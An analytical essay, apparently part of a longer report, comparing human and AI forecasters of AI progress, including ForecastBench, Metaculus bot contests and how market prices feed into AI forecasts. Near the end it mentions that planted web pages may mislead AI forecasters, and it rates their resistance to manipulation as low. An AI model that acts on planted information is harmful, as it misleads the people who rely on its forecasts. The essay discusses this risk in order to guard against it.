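Todd's October 2026 article compares more kinds of forecaster than any formal study of recent AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did better but still underestimated it, and that leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He estimates that developments these leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

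At the slow end of that range, the leaders' predictions took three times as long to come true as they had said. That error is proportionally large, but it amounts to only a year. Someone who predicts six months ahead can hardly be off by four years, as LEAP's experts were when FrontierMath scores in 2026 passed the level they had forecast for 2030. A proper comparison would require asking all the groups the same questions about the same dates.

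Todd already knew the results when he chose which questions to discuss. LEAP's members gave numbers on fixed questions, but company leaders choose what to predict in public, and people remember their boldest claims. Todd notes, for example, that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the recent advances in mathematics, in a forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". But so many public figures make predictions that at least one was likely to get this right.

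Todd has sat on LEAP since August 2025, so he was also grading himself and his fellow members. He acknowledges his own mistakes, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. His forecast of 6 hours for the time horizon seems to be on track, but his median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were much too low.

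Even so, Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters on AI agrees with the 2022 tournament, where the experts' AI forecasts were also more accurate. An organiser shouldn't assume that people who forecast elections well will also do best on AI. The case for listening to company leaders is weaker, because they have an incentive to be optimistic as well as inside knowledge, and Todd's rule of thumb might have failed badly in a year of slow AI progress.

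### AI forecasters catch up on ForecastBench

AI systems can now answer forecasting questions. The best ones break a question into parts, search for current news and data, have one or more language models produce estimates, and combine the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports on ForecastBench show how quickly these systems have improved.

In the original design, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark releases 1,000 questions about future events every two weeks, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from forecasting platforms and markets. Software generates the others from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of protests, with deadlines from a week to ten years away. Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions from the first set. The superforecasters' median forecast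 was more accurate than the best model's (p < 0.001), and the best models did about as well as the public.

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. Its comparison of superforecasters with the best system, from Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute also warned that its adjustment of the superforecasters' 2024 results for newer questions gets less reliable with time.

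Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research had shown that teams do better. More importantly, a system can do well by copying the forecasts it is given. *The Copier Line* explains that each question from a forecasting platform comes with that platform's forecast from ten days before the deadline for answers. Good Judgment points out that the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's answers and the market prices it was shown.

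Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no worse than the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had at times been below 90%. This is one event, and Good Judgment has an interest in the result. But the AI's reliance on market prices matters for a panel forecasting AI capabilities, because many of the panel's questions have no market price to copy.

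Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters by July on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only questions generated from data. These questions come with no crowd forecast to copy, so copying can't explain all of the AI systems' results. AI systems may have an advantage on such questions because they can look up and process far more numbers than a person would. Simple capability questions are more like these than like questions about wars or elections, because a benchmark score is also a number in a published series.

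### Ten bots against 274

Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which ten of its professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. The bot team's forecast combines the answers of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the bot team, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points per question.

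The points are based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, losing by 12.08 means that the bots gave that outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did, such as 62% instead of 70%. Losing by 0.26 means the probability was about a quarter of one percent lower.

The season's results are too imprecise to show that the two teams were equal. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be about six points in either direction. The trend over several seasons is more convincing. The bots lost by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and *FutureEval Spring Results* put the gap at 1.25 a year later, with a 95% interval from 4.87 in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots'.

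Adding more bots made the team less accurate, and the earlier formula for averages shows how this can happen. If we ignore shared bias and assume that any two bots' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten bots has 64% of a single bot's expected squared error, and the average of 274 has about 60%. The larger team is therefore more accurate only if its members' typical errors are no more than about 3% larger than those of the best ten. Many of the bots use the same few language models, so the correlation may be even higher, which would make the benefit of adding bots even smaller.

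But the organiser has to choose the ten without knowing how they will do. If all 274 bots were equally skilful, the ten with the best results on a set of questions would still score about 2.2 standard deviations above average by luck. A fair test picks the ten on one set of questions and scores them on another. Bots are easy to select this way because they can answer hundreds of questions that resolve within months. It would take years to learn as much about the members of an expert panel on AI.

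Forecaster rankings can be unstable, as in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted that only two of the humans in the spring 2026 top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer cup, the first time an AI had won. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict tests.

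The entrants also vary widely in accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with a news search but without the specialised companies' methods, came 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions in the spring cup. An organiser who asks an ordinary chatbot shouldn't expect results as good as the winner's.

### Can AI forecast AI?

An organiser can infer little about a panel's long-range AI forecasts from its success on short-range questions. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its community of forecasters by April and its professionals by mid-2027. By the summer, those professionals were barely ahead of the best bots. The projection was for individual models rather than teams, so this result doesn't refute it, but the result does show how quickly a forecast about AI can look cautious.

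AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best of both have done so year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI claimed a solution in September.

Some experts told the blog that this may be one large correlated error, and that the next could just as easily be in the opposite direction. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from how often something has happened and adjusting a little, works badly for AI. If they are right, selecting people or bots by their accuracy on elections and sport would favour those who rely on that method most. Selecting the ten best bots would then improve the team's forecasts on most questions but not on AI, where it could even make them worse.

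Instructions don't seem to fix this. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that an AI asked to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress just raises all its forecasts about AI, without working out the consequences. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to one trend if another continued.

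Unlike human experts, AI forecasters can be tested on past events by giving them only information from before those events. An organiser could take a model whose training ended in mid-2024, give it the benchmark records of the time, and ask for the scores at the end of 2025. Repeating this with different starting dates would show whether the model underestimates progress in every period or only when progress speeds up. Karger and colleagues warn that stated training dates can be wrong and that later training can add newer facts, so the organiser should first check whether the model's answers reveal information from after the starting date.

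For current questions, the organiser should run several AI forecasters on the day each wave opens and publish their answers as a separate line. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) similarly compares an expert panel, Metaculus and three AI forecasters on political questions. Including the AI answers in the panel's median would hide the comparison. It would also add to the correlation between members, since many of them may already use the same systems for research. Members should say when they have used these systems.

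Markets are losing their independence in the same way. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI use is spreading quickly on Kalshi and Polymarket, and that a founder of Preseen expects AI systems to dominate trading there. If AI systems use market prices as inputs and their trades move those prices, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

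### Matching the method to the purpose

An organiser who needs an answer within the hour has to use a trend line, a market or an AI forecaster. Hiring superforecasters for a single job takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten. No method has a reliable record on questions about 2035 or 2040, so the quality of the reasons behind a forecast matters more, and panels and modelling groups give the best reasons.

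Each method is vulnerable to manipulation in a different way. One member of a 339-person panel who switches from 20% to 100% moves the average by about a quarter of a percentage point and barely affects the median. A rich trader can move the price in a quiet market much further, at least until others trade against it. A planted web page may mislead an AI forecaster. A developer can distort a trend line by training on the benchmark.

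I would use the trend lines as the standing baseline and spend the panel's time on the questions where members think the trend will break.

| Method | Speed | Long horizons | Reasons | Resistance to manipulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Weeks | Can ask about any date, accuracy unproven | Many people's, including dissenters' | High, if membership is by invitation | High |
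| Prediction market | Minutes | Poor, because money is tied up | None required | Low when few people trade | Low to read, higher to set up and subsidise |
| Metaculus | Hours to days | Can ask about any date, accuracy unproven | Optional comments | Moderate, because anyone can join | Low to read |
| Trend line | Minutes after a new measurement | Good only while the trend lasts | A rule, but no causes | High if the rule is fixed and the test is secure | Very low, if someone else runs the tests |
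| Small modelling group | Days to weeks | Can model a change of pace, accuracy unproven | Detailed, with assumptions that readers can change | Depends on a few people | A few salaries |
| AI forecasters | Minutes to hours | Untested | Long and immediate, but may repeat market prices | Low if they trust planted or copied information | Low per question |
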